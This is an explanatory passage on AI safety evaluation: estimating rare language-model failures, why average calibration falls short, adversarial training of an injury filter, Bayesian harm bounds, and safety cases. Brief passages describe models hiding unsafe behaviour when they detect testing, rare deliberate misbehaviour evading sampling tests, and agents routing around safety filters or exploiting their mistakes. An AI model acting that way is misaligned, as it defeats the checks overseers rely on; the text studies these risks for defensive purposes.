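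*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies an established technique called adaptive multilevel splitting to a language model's internal states. The technique replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. For instance, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine probabilities of 1/10.

1. Software draws a population of internal states from a distribution fitted to real ones. It scores each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
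2. It sets a threshold that some share of the population reaches, such as a tenth, and discards the rest.
3. It copies the survivors to refill the population, then moves the copies randomly without letting them fall below the threshold.
4. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the target token wins, and multiplies the shares together.

On Wu and Hilton's models, the importance-sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from token to token.

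Splitting is accurate only if the fitted distribution matches the real internal states far out in the tail, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor match there. Some of the artificial states may not correspond to any possible text. The experiments were also far from practical use, since the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the failure was a single token that a simple filter could block. Parulekar and Liu regard the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certificates.

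### Why ECE cannot judge tiny probabilities

Comparing such estimates requires a measure that distinguishes a failure rate of 0.00001 from one of 0.0000001. Over a billion answers, the first produces about 10,000 failures and the second about 100. ECE adds up absolute gaps between predicted and actual rates, so confusing the two changes it by at most about 0.00001. An ECE of 0.01, which would be excellent for a current language model, is a thousand times larger. Test data would rarely reveal the mistake either, since a test with 10,000 marked answers has a 90% chance of containing no failures at the higher rate and a 99.9% chance at the lower one.

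The Brier score has the same weakness because it squares these tiny gaps. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability q and the estimate p:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

It penalises underestimates far more than overestimates and is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

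q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are almost equal, and a higher α penalises underestimates more. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the loss becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Reporting the true probability always gives the lowest loss. The table uses α = 1.5 and the paper's corresponding ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

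| True probability | Estimate | Absolute gap | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Parulekar and Liu's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 94 | 16 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 | 16 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Infinite | About 3,400 |

Which method looked best depended on the loss. At α = 1.5, splitting did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, and the loss penalizes underestimates heavily. An operator therefore has to decide how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm before choosing an estimator.

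Computing even these losses requires true probabilities, and in this case the reference values were uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, a sample of 4.3 billion inputs contains only about four occurrences, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. For a large model on realistic prompts, there would usually be no reference value.

### How many safe responses before an unsafe one

People may send the same prompt to a model thousands of times, and one of the responses may eventually be unsafe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how many responses it takes to get an unsafe one. The method gives each prompt a lower bound on this number, and the bounds hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. If a prompt produces an unsafe response once in 1,000 tries on average,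 the highest bound with at least a 90% chance of holding is 106.

For most prompts, the first unsafe response doesn't appear within any affordable number of tries. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods:

1. A model learns from one set of prompts to predict the quantiles of T for a new prompt, meaning the number of responses by which a given share of first failures would have occurred.
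2. For a second set, software chooses at random which prompts to sample, with probabilities that keep the expected number of responses within a budget. It samples each chosen prompt up to a predicted quantile.
3. It weights each sampled prompt by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that the sampled prompts stand in for the others.
4. It then picks the highest quantile level at which the estimated share of broken bounds is at most 10%.

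The guarantee allows for sampling error and holds even if the predictions in the first step are poor, although the bounds are then less informative. One test used the small open model Llama 3.2 1B, with Detoxify again classifying responses as toxic or not. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the theorem guarantees coverage of about 85.6%, at 95% confidence. The measured coverage was close to 90% at every budget.

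These bounds do not reach very low failure rates. With that test's settings, L can be at most twice the average number of responses the budget allows per prompt, and it stayed below 2,400. A bound of 2,400 corresponds to a prompt that produces an unsafe response about once in 23,000 tries. But Davidov and colleagues note that a well-trained model might need around 100 million tries to produce one.

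The coverage is also an average over prompts, as in standard conformal prediction. An operator can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold, because the bounds that fail may be concentrated in that group.

### When use differs from testing

All these methods assume that the test queries resemble those in use. Jones and colleagues assume that the two distributions are equal, and Davidov and colleagues require both sets of prompts to be drawn independently from the same population. Estimates of very low failure rates are especially sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the system fails 1% of the time on a kind of query that makes up one in 100 million test queries, which adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the overall failure rate. If new users or an attacker raise its share to one in 10,000, it adds 10⁻⁶, or 10,000 times as much.

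Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing test queries from recent use and repeating the forecast as new queries arrive, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This helps with gradual change but not with an attacker who adapts to the model. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on an artificial distribution that gives at least a small probability to every input that might occur in use. Dangerous inputs could be extremely rare in that distribution, so developers would have to estimate even smaller probabilities, and the result would not be the failure rate in actual use. A system that misbehaved deliberately but rarely enough could pass any test that relies on sampling.

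## The argument for demanding more than average calibration

Since testing can rarely establish very low failure rates, a developer may want to point to a good calibration record instead. The argument against relying on such a record in safety-critical uses has three premises:

1. In some uses, a single failure does harm that no number of successes can make good.
2. A system can be calibrated on average while its errors fall together on exactly those cases.
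3. Those cases can become more common in use than they were in testing.

Average calibration therefore cannot by itself show that such a use is safe, though a calibrated system may still be safe and its calibration may be part of the evidence for that. The first two premises are almost enough to support this conclusion. The third addresses the objection that the dangerous cases are too rare to matter.

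### Failures that cannot be made good

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the opposite, low-stakes situation, where a few bad decisions make little difference. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

In his formal version, the aim is for the system to fall short of an ideal one by no more than about ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can change the total value, k is the number of decisions the system makes before engineers can retrain it on the latest data, and T is the total number of decisions. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, the permitted shortfall over 100 million decisions is a million, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision can change the total value by a million, the permitted shortfall rises to 10,000 per decision, which makes the bound useless.

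Average calibration works well in low-stakes settings. When the inputs change, the scores may be wrong for a while, but the errors do little harm and engineers can recalibrate. Christiano notes that his bound rests on mathematical assumptions that neural networks do not meet, and he gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for them. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to great harm if nobody understands what the system is doing.

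The delay k matters as much as the size of the harm. A wrong dose in a draft prescription is a low-stakes error if a pharmacist checks every draft, but the same dose sent straight to an infusion pump may kill the patient. An operator can sometimes turn a high-stakes use into a low-stakes one by making actions slower or easier to undo.

A decision theorist may object that high stakes need no separate treatment, because the threshold rule τ = 1 − r/L already covers a catastrophe as an error with a very large loss L. If L is ten million times the cost of a review, r, the threshold is 0.9999999. Treating the loss as infinite would not help, because reviewers also make mistakes and every option would then have infinite expected loss.

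The objection is sound if the probabilities are right for the case at hand. Average calibration does not ensure that, because the errors may all fall on the queries where they do the most harm. Suppose a system advises the operators of a chemical plant and gives every answer a calibrated score of 0.9999999, but its one wrong answer in ten million always comes when a reactor is overheating. Under the threshold rule, the operators would act on that answer without reviewing it.

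An average can also understate harm if it is taken over the wrong unit. *G-CARB* (2026) considers AI agents that take long sequences of actions. If a run has 20 actions and only the last one causes harm, the harm per action is 1/20, which meets a limit of 5%. Half of all runs could end in harm without any run exceeding that limit. The paper therefore measures harm over the whole run.

### Whether a cautious threshold is enough

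The second premise follows from arithmetic, since a set of answers can be calibrated even if every answer in a small enough subset is wrong. The practical objection is that a strict threshold may leave so few errors that it hardly matters which answers are wrong.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They define a high-stakes task as one that requires both good average performance and no catastrophic failures. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* similarly measures ordinary performance and the probability of catastrophe separately. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, in the 2022 paper, was a sentence in which a story character is injured.

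A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A small classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and software rejected the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that barely affected quality as judged by human raters, which was about 0.2%. A sentence was therefore accepted only if the classifier was at least 99.8% confident that it did not introduce an injury.

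Four classifiers were trained on 166,210 labelled examples each. The first used ordinary examples, and each of the others added examples from a new kind of attack. In the first attack, people wrote texts containing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those texts. In the third, people rewrote texts with a tool that showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements. The table gives the results on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries.

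| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless sentences rejected | Estimated injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

These results support the objection. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained injuries, and the cautious threshold reduced that rate by a factor of several hundred, even with the classifier that had not been trained on any attacks. Filtering barely reduced quality; raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49% to 50% of the time.

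However, attackers still found confident errors. With the tool, people needed an average of 13 minutes to find an injury that the first classifier accepted, and 26 minutes for the last classifier. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Training on attacks roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure but did not remove the failures, and it made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

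After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The last classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, so it would have passed the filter. The team also found that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. Even at a threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training.

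The low failure rate on ordinary stories also offers limited reassurance. At two to five failures per 100,000 sentences, a service that produced 100 million sentences would let through 2,000 to 5,000 that describe injuries. The estimates rest on two or three missed examples, and Ziegler and colleagues say that their error margins are probably too narrow. Caution was also unusually easy in this task, because the model could replace the 50% to 60% of proposed sentences that the filter rejected. A doctor who rejects half of a system's diagnoses still has to diagnose those patients some other way.

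Longer search times are weak evidence of safety because they depend on the attackers. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested five defences for image classifiers that had looked effective. Stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of four to below 10%, including two that had scored 75% under the original attacks. The defences had made errors harder to find without eliminating them.

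Researchers have therefore since tried to estimate the remaining risk directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a catastrophe detector that is practical to use in training but not on every output afterwards. The goal is to estimate the probability that the trained model still produces something the detector would flag. Wu and Hilton attempted such estimates for much simpler failures in their experiments on tiny models, described in the previous section.

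### Closed and stable inputs

The third premise does not hold for every use. A camera above a conveyor belt may photograph one type of part in fixed lighting for years. If nothing changes, dangerous cases stay as common as they were in testing, and the manufacturer can collect enough of them to measure the error rate on them directly. A low error rate would also answer the second premise. For such uses, a calibration record and a test on the dangerous cases may be enough.

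The manufacturer still has to make sure the inputs stay the same, since a supplier may change the alloy or dust may gather on the lens. Few uses of language models have inputs this stable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. Keeping the inputs stable would not help if the model could distinguish a test from real use.

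A safety filter can change the inputs it receives. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies filters that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. If the mix of proposed actions stays fixed, calibration can limit the average rate of missed dangers. But an agent may respond to a blocked command by trying another route, perhaps one absent from the calibration data. Recordings of the agent working without a filter may therefore not show how often the filter will fail. Ray also shows that calibration on harmless inputs does not hold for attacked inputs without an extra margin.

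### Whether anything stronger is achievable

A critic can accept all three premises and still object that there is nothing better to demand. The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any input that could occur. As Uesato and colleagues point out, computing it directly would mean searching all possible inputs, and their number grows exponentially with input size. It would also require the right answer to each one. Navaie, who argues for worst-case standards, concedes that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. The impossibility results for conditional coverage also support the objection, since guarantees for every input without assumptions require uselessly large prediction sets.

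Strict limits can also make a system useless. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes an application in which treating everyone caused harm in 3.92% of cases, above the limit of 2.5%. Treating no one met the limit but gave almost no benefit. The paper's method chose whom to treat. It kept the harm rate at 2.5% or 2.1%, depending on the version, and gave much more benefit.

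To block the right actions, a filter needs a score that separates harmful actions from harmless ones. *G-CARB* gives a formula for how many harmless actions the filter must block when the score doesn't separate them. If a share p of runs would end in a harmful action, and the limit on harmful runs is α, the filter must block at least a share 1 − α/p of the harmless actions that it can't distinguish from harmful ones. With p = 20% and α = 1%, it must block at least 95% of them.

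Refusing to use a system can also do harm. A program that reads scans may make a few confident errors and still miss fewer tumours than the doctors it assists. A standard based only on the program's failures would keep it out of hospitals, and patients would die as a result. The comparison has to cover the worst outcomes of both options, which average figures do not show.

These objections apply to demanding perfection, but the argument shows only that average calibration is too little. Many possible requirements fall between that and a guarantee for every input. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes a weaker demand from Christiano, that a model should always behave acceptably and do well on average. Applied to confidence scores, this would let a system be too cautious on unfamiliar cases as long as it never gave a high score to a catastrophically wrong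 answer. Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible failure is. He cites the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour only as an analogy, because AI alignment lacks the failure statistics needed to make such a number meaningful.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position. It asks how to limit the probability that an action causes harm when several theories of the world fit the data. The paper compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can hide a minority's correct warning. The highest estimate is never below the correct member's, but a committee with every conceivable theory would include one that predicts disaster from any action. The method therefore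 uses the highest estimate among only those members whose theories remain plausible.

1. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. Software ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
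3. It takes the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts, and blocks the action if that number exceeds a limit.

Suppose four theories remain, with the weights and predictions below.

| Theory | Weight | Share of combined weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 30% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 95% |

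The weighted average chance of harm is 4.4%, so a filter with a 5% limit on that average would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the method keeps A, B and C, and blocks the action because its estimate is 30%. With α = 0.01 it also keeps D, and the estimate rises to 95%. With α = 0.1 it keeps only A and B, and the estimate falls to 0.2%.

The guarantee depends on the prior weight w of the true theory. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the method's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The proof works because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. One divided by the true theory's weight does not rise on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that is never expected to rise, which has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. For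 δ = 0.05, the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below w/20. Otherwise its weight stays at or above w/20, which is greater than α, and since the combined weights never exceed 1, the method keeps the theory.

The paper has a simpler rule for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The rule uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, which is C in the table. The resulting estimate is eventually high enough, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

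### What the harm bound assumes and costs

Calibration averages over inputs, whereas this bound, if it holds, holds for every action at once, including the rare and harmful ones. It avoids the impossibility results by making the strong assumption that the true theory is on the list from the start and has a positive prior weight. The obstacle to conditional coverage is that outcomes can jump suddenly at a single untested input, and the bound covers such a jump only if some theory on the list predicts it.

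The smaller the true theory's prior weight, the more theories the method has to keep. If w is 0.01, 95% confidence requires α below 0.0005. If describing the true theory takes 1,000 bits and each bit halves the prior weight, α has to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Even with α that small, data quickly eliminate theories that predict them badly. But if two theories agree on all the data and disagree only about an untested action, their relative weights never change. If one of them predicts disaster, the method may keep blocking a safe action indefinitely.

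Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety. The test used 1,024 theories with equal prior weights, and each game lasted at most 25 rounds. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α below 0.00005.

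With α near 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a filter that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test shows that the method can prevent harm, but not that it balances safety and usefulness better than averaging does.

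The risk limit for each action also has to account for the number of actions taken. Even a filter that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If every action carried that risk, 93% of 25-round games would end in an explosion.

The paper lists over-caution as the first of six open problems. Others include computing the weights for realistic theories, quickly finding the most cautious plausible theory, and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something a theory can predict. A practical system would use a neural network to approximate these calculations, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find the network's mistakes. The bound would then have the same problem as the third premise, because the agent would make those mistakes more common than they were in testing.

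### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also by Bengio and coauthors, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without pursuing goals of its own. As a safety filter, it would raise a warning if the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. The second condition applies the same caution to ambiguous instructions.

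Engineers who assess software reliability have developed a similar idea. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers an assessor who can justify only some beliefs about a program before testing it. The method updates every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst resulting value, such as the lowest probability that the program will handle its next tasks correctly. As the assessor justifies more beliefs, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation. The assessor doesn't have to defend one exact prior, but the result can still be too optimistic if one of the initial beliefs is false.

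*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory behind Scientist AI and addresses the danger that the predictor might mislead people. The training data separate what people have claimed from what is known to be true, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A filter compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the odds too much, although silence can also do harm.

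The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm above a chosen level despite the filter. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The paper argues that predictors that do this are very rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training directly favours them.

This result covers a different kind of failure from the one in the second premise. It excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and a confident error about a rare disease could be one of these. It also measures safety against what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the available data, which may not reveal the hazard. The filter uses a single estimate of the probability of harm, whereas the 2024 method used the most cautious plausible theory. In the four-theory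 example, the filter's estimate would be 4.4%, compared with 30% under the 2024 method. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore presents Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

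## What a safety case needs from an uncertainty estimate

Operators who accept that average calibration is not enough must still decide what evidence would be sufficient. Safety-critical industries usually set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the first safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A confidence score can supply some of the evidence, but the case must also include evidence of how reliable the score is.

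### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the system misses fewer than one heart attack in 1,000". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as test results or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, establishes the claim above it. The case forms a tree, with one broad claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

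Most steps in the tree also need a side-claim that justifies them. If a developer cites a system's record on last year's patients to show that it will rarely be wrong about future patients, the side-claim is that future patients will resemble last year's. Assumptions such as exchangeability enter a safety case as side-claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. A defeater can contradict a claim directly. For example, a missed heart attack would contradict the claim that the system never misses one. A defeater can also cast doubt on the evidence, for example if a doctor marked the test cases carelessly, or on the inference from the evidence to the claim, for example if the test patients were younger than the patients the system will be used on.

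### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a claim

A safety case for a system with confidence scores involves two separate probabilities. The first is the system's score for a single answer, such as a 0.99 probability that this patient can safely wait. Patients with low scores see a doctor. The second is the assessor's confidence in a claim in the safety case, such as being 95% sure that the system's error rate is below one in 1,000. If that confidence is low, the clinic does not use the system.

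*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) makes a similar distinction for ordinary software. A failure rate expresses uncertainty about which future inputs will make a program fail, and the assessor's confidence expresses uncertainty about the failure rate itself. More testing can reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate without changing the rate.

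The strength of a claim is easy to confuse with the confidence it deserves when the claim itself contains a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can trade strength for confidence. For example, an assessor may have better grounds for believing "The chance of losses above a stated sum is at most 1%" than the stronger claim "The system poses no cyber risk", which deserves little confidence.

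### A medical assistant that refers cases to a doctor

Suppose an assistant reads a million patients' descriptions of their symptoms each year. It tells 900,000 of them that they can wait, sends 20,000 to hospital, and refers the 80,000 cases with low confidence scores to a doctor. Of the million patients, 10,000 are dangerously ill. The top claim of the safety case is that at most 1% of these 10,000 are wrongly told to wait, whether by the assistant or by a doctor. The developer has to show five things:

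1. The assistant itself wrongly reassures at most 0.1% of dangerously ill patients, or 10 a year.
2. The evidence for this limit justifies a stated level of confidence, such as 95%.
3. The limit applies to a stated range of patients, symptoms, languages and software versions.
4. A safe procedure takes over when the assistant leaves that range.
5. Doctors recognise enough of the dangerous cases that the assistant refers to them.

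Calibration gives little support for the limit of 0.1%. If all 900,000 reassuring answers have a calibrated score of 0.999, 900 of them will be wrong. Each error is a dangerously ill patient, so the assistant wrongly reassures 9% of the 10,000. Reducing the errors to 10 would take a calibrated score of about 0.99999. Calibration concerns the error rate among patients who received a given score, whereas the claim concerns the error rate among patients who are dangerously ill. The developer therefore has to identify dangerous cases from what later happened to the patients, because relying on the assistant's own judgement would leave its misses out of the count.

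By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit takes about 3,000 dangerous cases with no wrong reassurances. A random sample would need about 300,000 patients to include that many. Hospital records supply dangerous cases much faster, but they cover only people who reached a hospital. They may miss patients whose symptoms looked mild and who died at home, and confident errors are most likely in these cases.

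The stated range must specify the exact model and prompt. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. The version that passed the tests may therefore no longer be the one giving advice. A safety case can require the operator to keep using the tested version, or to repeat the tests and send more cases to doctors until the results are in.

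In this example, sending everyone to a doctor when conditions change would mean 12.5 times as many consultations. The developer has to show that the clinic can provide them, or that some other procedure is safe. Someone also has to notice that conditions have changed. Confidence scores can't be relied on to drop when this happens, since the language models tested by Obadinma and Zhu stayed fairly confident even after most of a question was removed.

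Whether the assistant is useful at all can depend on whether the cases with low scores are also the ones doctors find hard. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 2% of dangerous cases, or 200 a year, and 3,000 of the dangerous cases have low scores and go to a doctor.

| Where the doctors' 200 misses would fall | Missed by doctors after referral | Wrongly reassured by the assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
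| Evenly across all dangerous cases | 60 | 10 | 70 (0.7%) |
| Entirely among the cases the assistant refers | 200 | 10 | 210 (2.1%) |

If the doctors' misses are spread evenly across all cases, the clinic meets its 1% limit and does much better than doctors alone. If the misses all fall among the referred cases, the clinic exceeds the limit and does slightly worse than doctors alone, even though the assistant's error rate is the same. The developer therefore has to measure the doctors' accuracy on referred cases, because their overall accuracy can be misleading.

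A doctor who checked the assistant's reassuring answers might still miss all ten errors, because the symptoms that misled the assistant could mislead the doctor too.

### Which guarantee supports which claim

The next table matches the guarantees from earlier sections to claims about the medical assistant. The last column lists the main things the developer would have to establish separately.

| Guarantee | Claim it can support | What the case must add |
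|---|---|---|
| Average calibration | Among all patients with a score of 0.999, about one answer in 1,000 is wrong | How many of the errors concern dangerously ill patients |
| Calibration within groups | The same holds for each named group, such as patients over 80 | That the groups cover the known dangers and the tolerance is tight enough for small groups |
| Marginal coverage | The list of possible diagnoses includes the right one for 95% of patients | That the misses do not fall on the worst diseases, and that doctors can use the lists |
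| Coverage for each true disease | The list includes a heart attack for 95% of patients who are having one | That patients with unusual symptoms are safe too |
| Certified bound | Changes to a scan within a stated range cannot move the score past a stated limit | That the original score was right and real changes stay within the range |
| Limit on CVaR | The average harm in the worst 1% of cases stays below a set level | A defensible scale of harm and enough severe cases to measure it |
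| Limit from tests without a failure | At most 0.1% of dangerously ill patients get false reassurance, with 95% confidence | That the test cases resemble future ones and the marking is right |
| Forecast from near misses | The worst of many future queries is likely to stay below a stated risk | That the extrapolation holds and no new kind of query appears |
| Coverage on any sequence | The long-run share of misses stays near its target as patients change | That doctors learn the outcomes quickly and early misses are tolerable |
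| Most cautious plausible theory | The estimated chance of harm is at least as high as the true one | That the true theory is on the list with enough prior weight |

Two rows come close to the claim about false reassurance, because both consider only patients who have the disease. Conformal prediction needs only 999 cases of a disease to set a finite threshold at 99.9% coverage, but its guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The 3,000 error-free tests instead give 95% confidence that this particular system meets the limit.

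### How doubt limits the claim

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the assistant wrongly reassures fewer than one in 10,000 dangerously ill patients, and knows nothing more. It is tempting to carry on as if the rate were one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues calculate what the assessor can actually claim. With y for the claimed limit and x for the doubt about it, the worst case is that the rate equals y if the claim is true and equals 1 if it is false. The expected failure rate is then

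(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

With a doubt of x = 0.01 and a claimed limit of y = 0.0001, this comes to 0.0101, about a hundred times the claimed limit. Among 10,000 dangerous cases, the assessor should allow for 101 expected failures instead of one. Nearly all of that total comes from the 1% doubt, so making the claim ten times stricter at the same level of confidence would barely change the result.

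Bishop and colleagues developed the calculation in response to a decision about the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. After reviewing the whole plant, regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Part of the reasoning was that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 made it safe to treat one in 1,000 as true. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the one in 10,000 figure. Later tests under realistic conditions did support one in 1,000 with high confidence.

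*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a similar example for aircraft. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of an accident of up to about one in 1,000 per flight. The figures are hypothetical, but certified systems sometimes prove far more dangerous than claimed in their safety cases. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

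An assessor can lower the worst-case expected failure rate by adding a backup claim that holds even if the main claim is false. Suppose separate evidence shows that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1% in any case. The worst-case expected rate then falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0002. But the backup claim could also be false. If there is a 0.1% chance that both claims are false, the worst-case expected rate rises to about 0.0012, mostly because of that 0.1%. Strigini uses backup claims to explain why regulators are right to welcome evidence that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

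### Conservative Bayesian inference

Failure-free operation also reduces the worst case. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates the reduction by updating every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs and taking the worst result. Here the only stated belief is 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001.

Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all of the 99% exactly at y and all of the 1% at a single higher rate z. The expected failure rate after n clean cases is then

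[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

with z chosen to make this as large as possible. A very high z would have produced a failure by now, and a very low one does little harm. The worst value is in between, at roughly 1/n in this example. The table applies the formula to the medical assistant.

| Dangerous cases without a failure | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
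| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 |

A hundred cases thus remove most of the penalty for doubt, but only because the assessor was already 99% sure of the claim for other reasons. Reaching 99% confidence in a limit of 0.0001 by testing alone takes about 46,000 cases without a failure, and the assessor can't count any of those cases again among the hundred. The figures also assume that someone has correctly established each patient's outcome.

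The result never drops below 0.0001, however long the record, because the worst-case prior puts no probability on lower rates. Bishop and colleagues show that it can drop further if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. They consider this belief plausible for a very simple system whose correctness engineers have partly proved. It would be hard to defend for a neural network that reads free text. The result also applies only to the next case, so an assessor who wants the chance of a whole year without a failure has to find a different worst-case prior.

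The 2025 extension, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gives a general solution for beliefs about any number of ranges of the failure rate, including after the system has failed in testing. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely must first see it handle 4,602 demands without a failure, while one who commits only to what that belief implies about three ranges may need 46,861. If the system fails once during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

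The extension also shows that an assessor can conclude little from very sparse beliefs. If the assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, one observed failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, regardless of the number of successes. This is because the stated beliefs don't rule out a system that almost always fails. With three ranges, the guaranteed chance can stay above zero, but for some choices of range, no amount of testing can reach the target after a failure.

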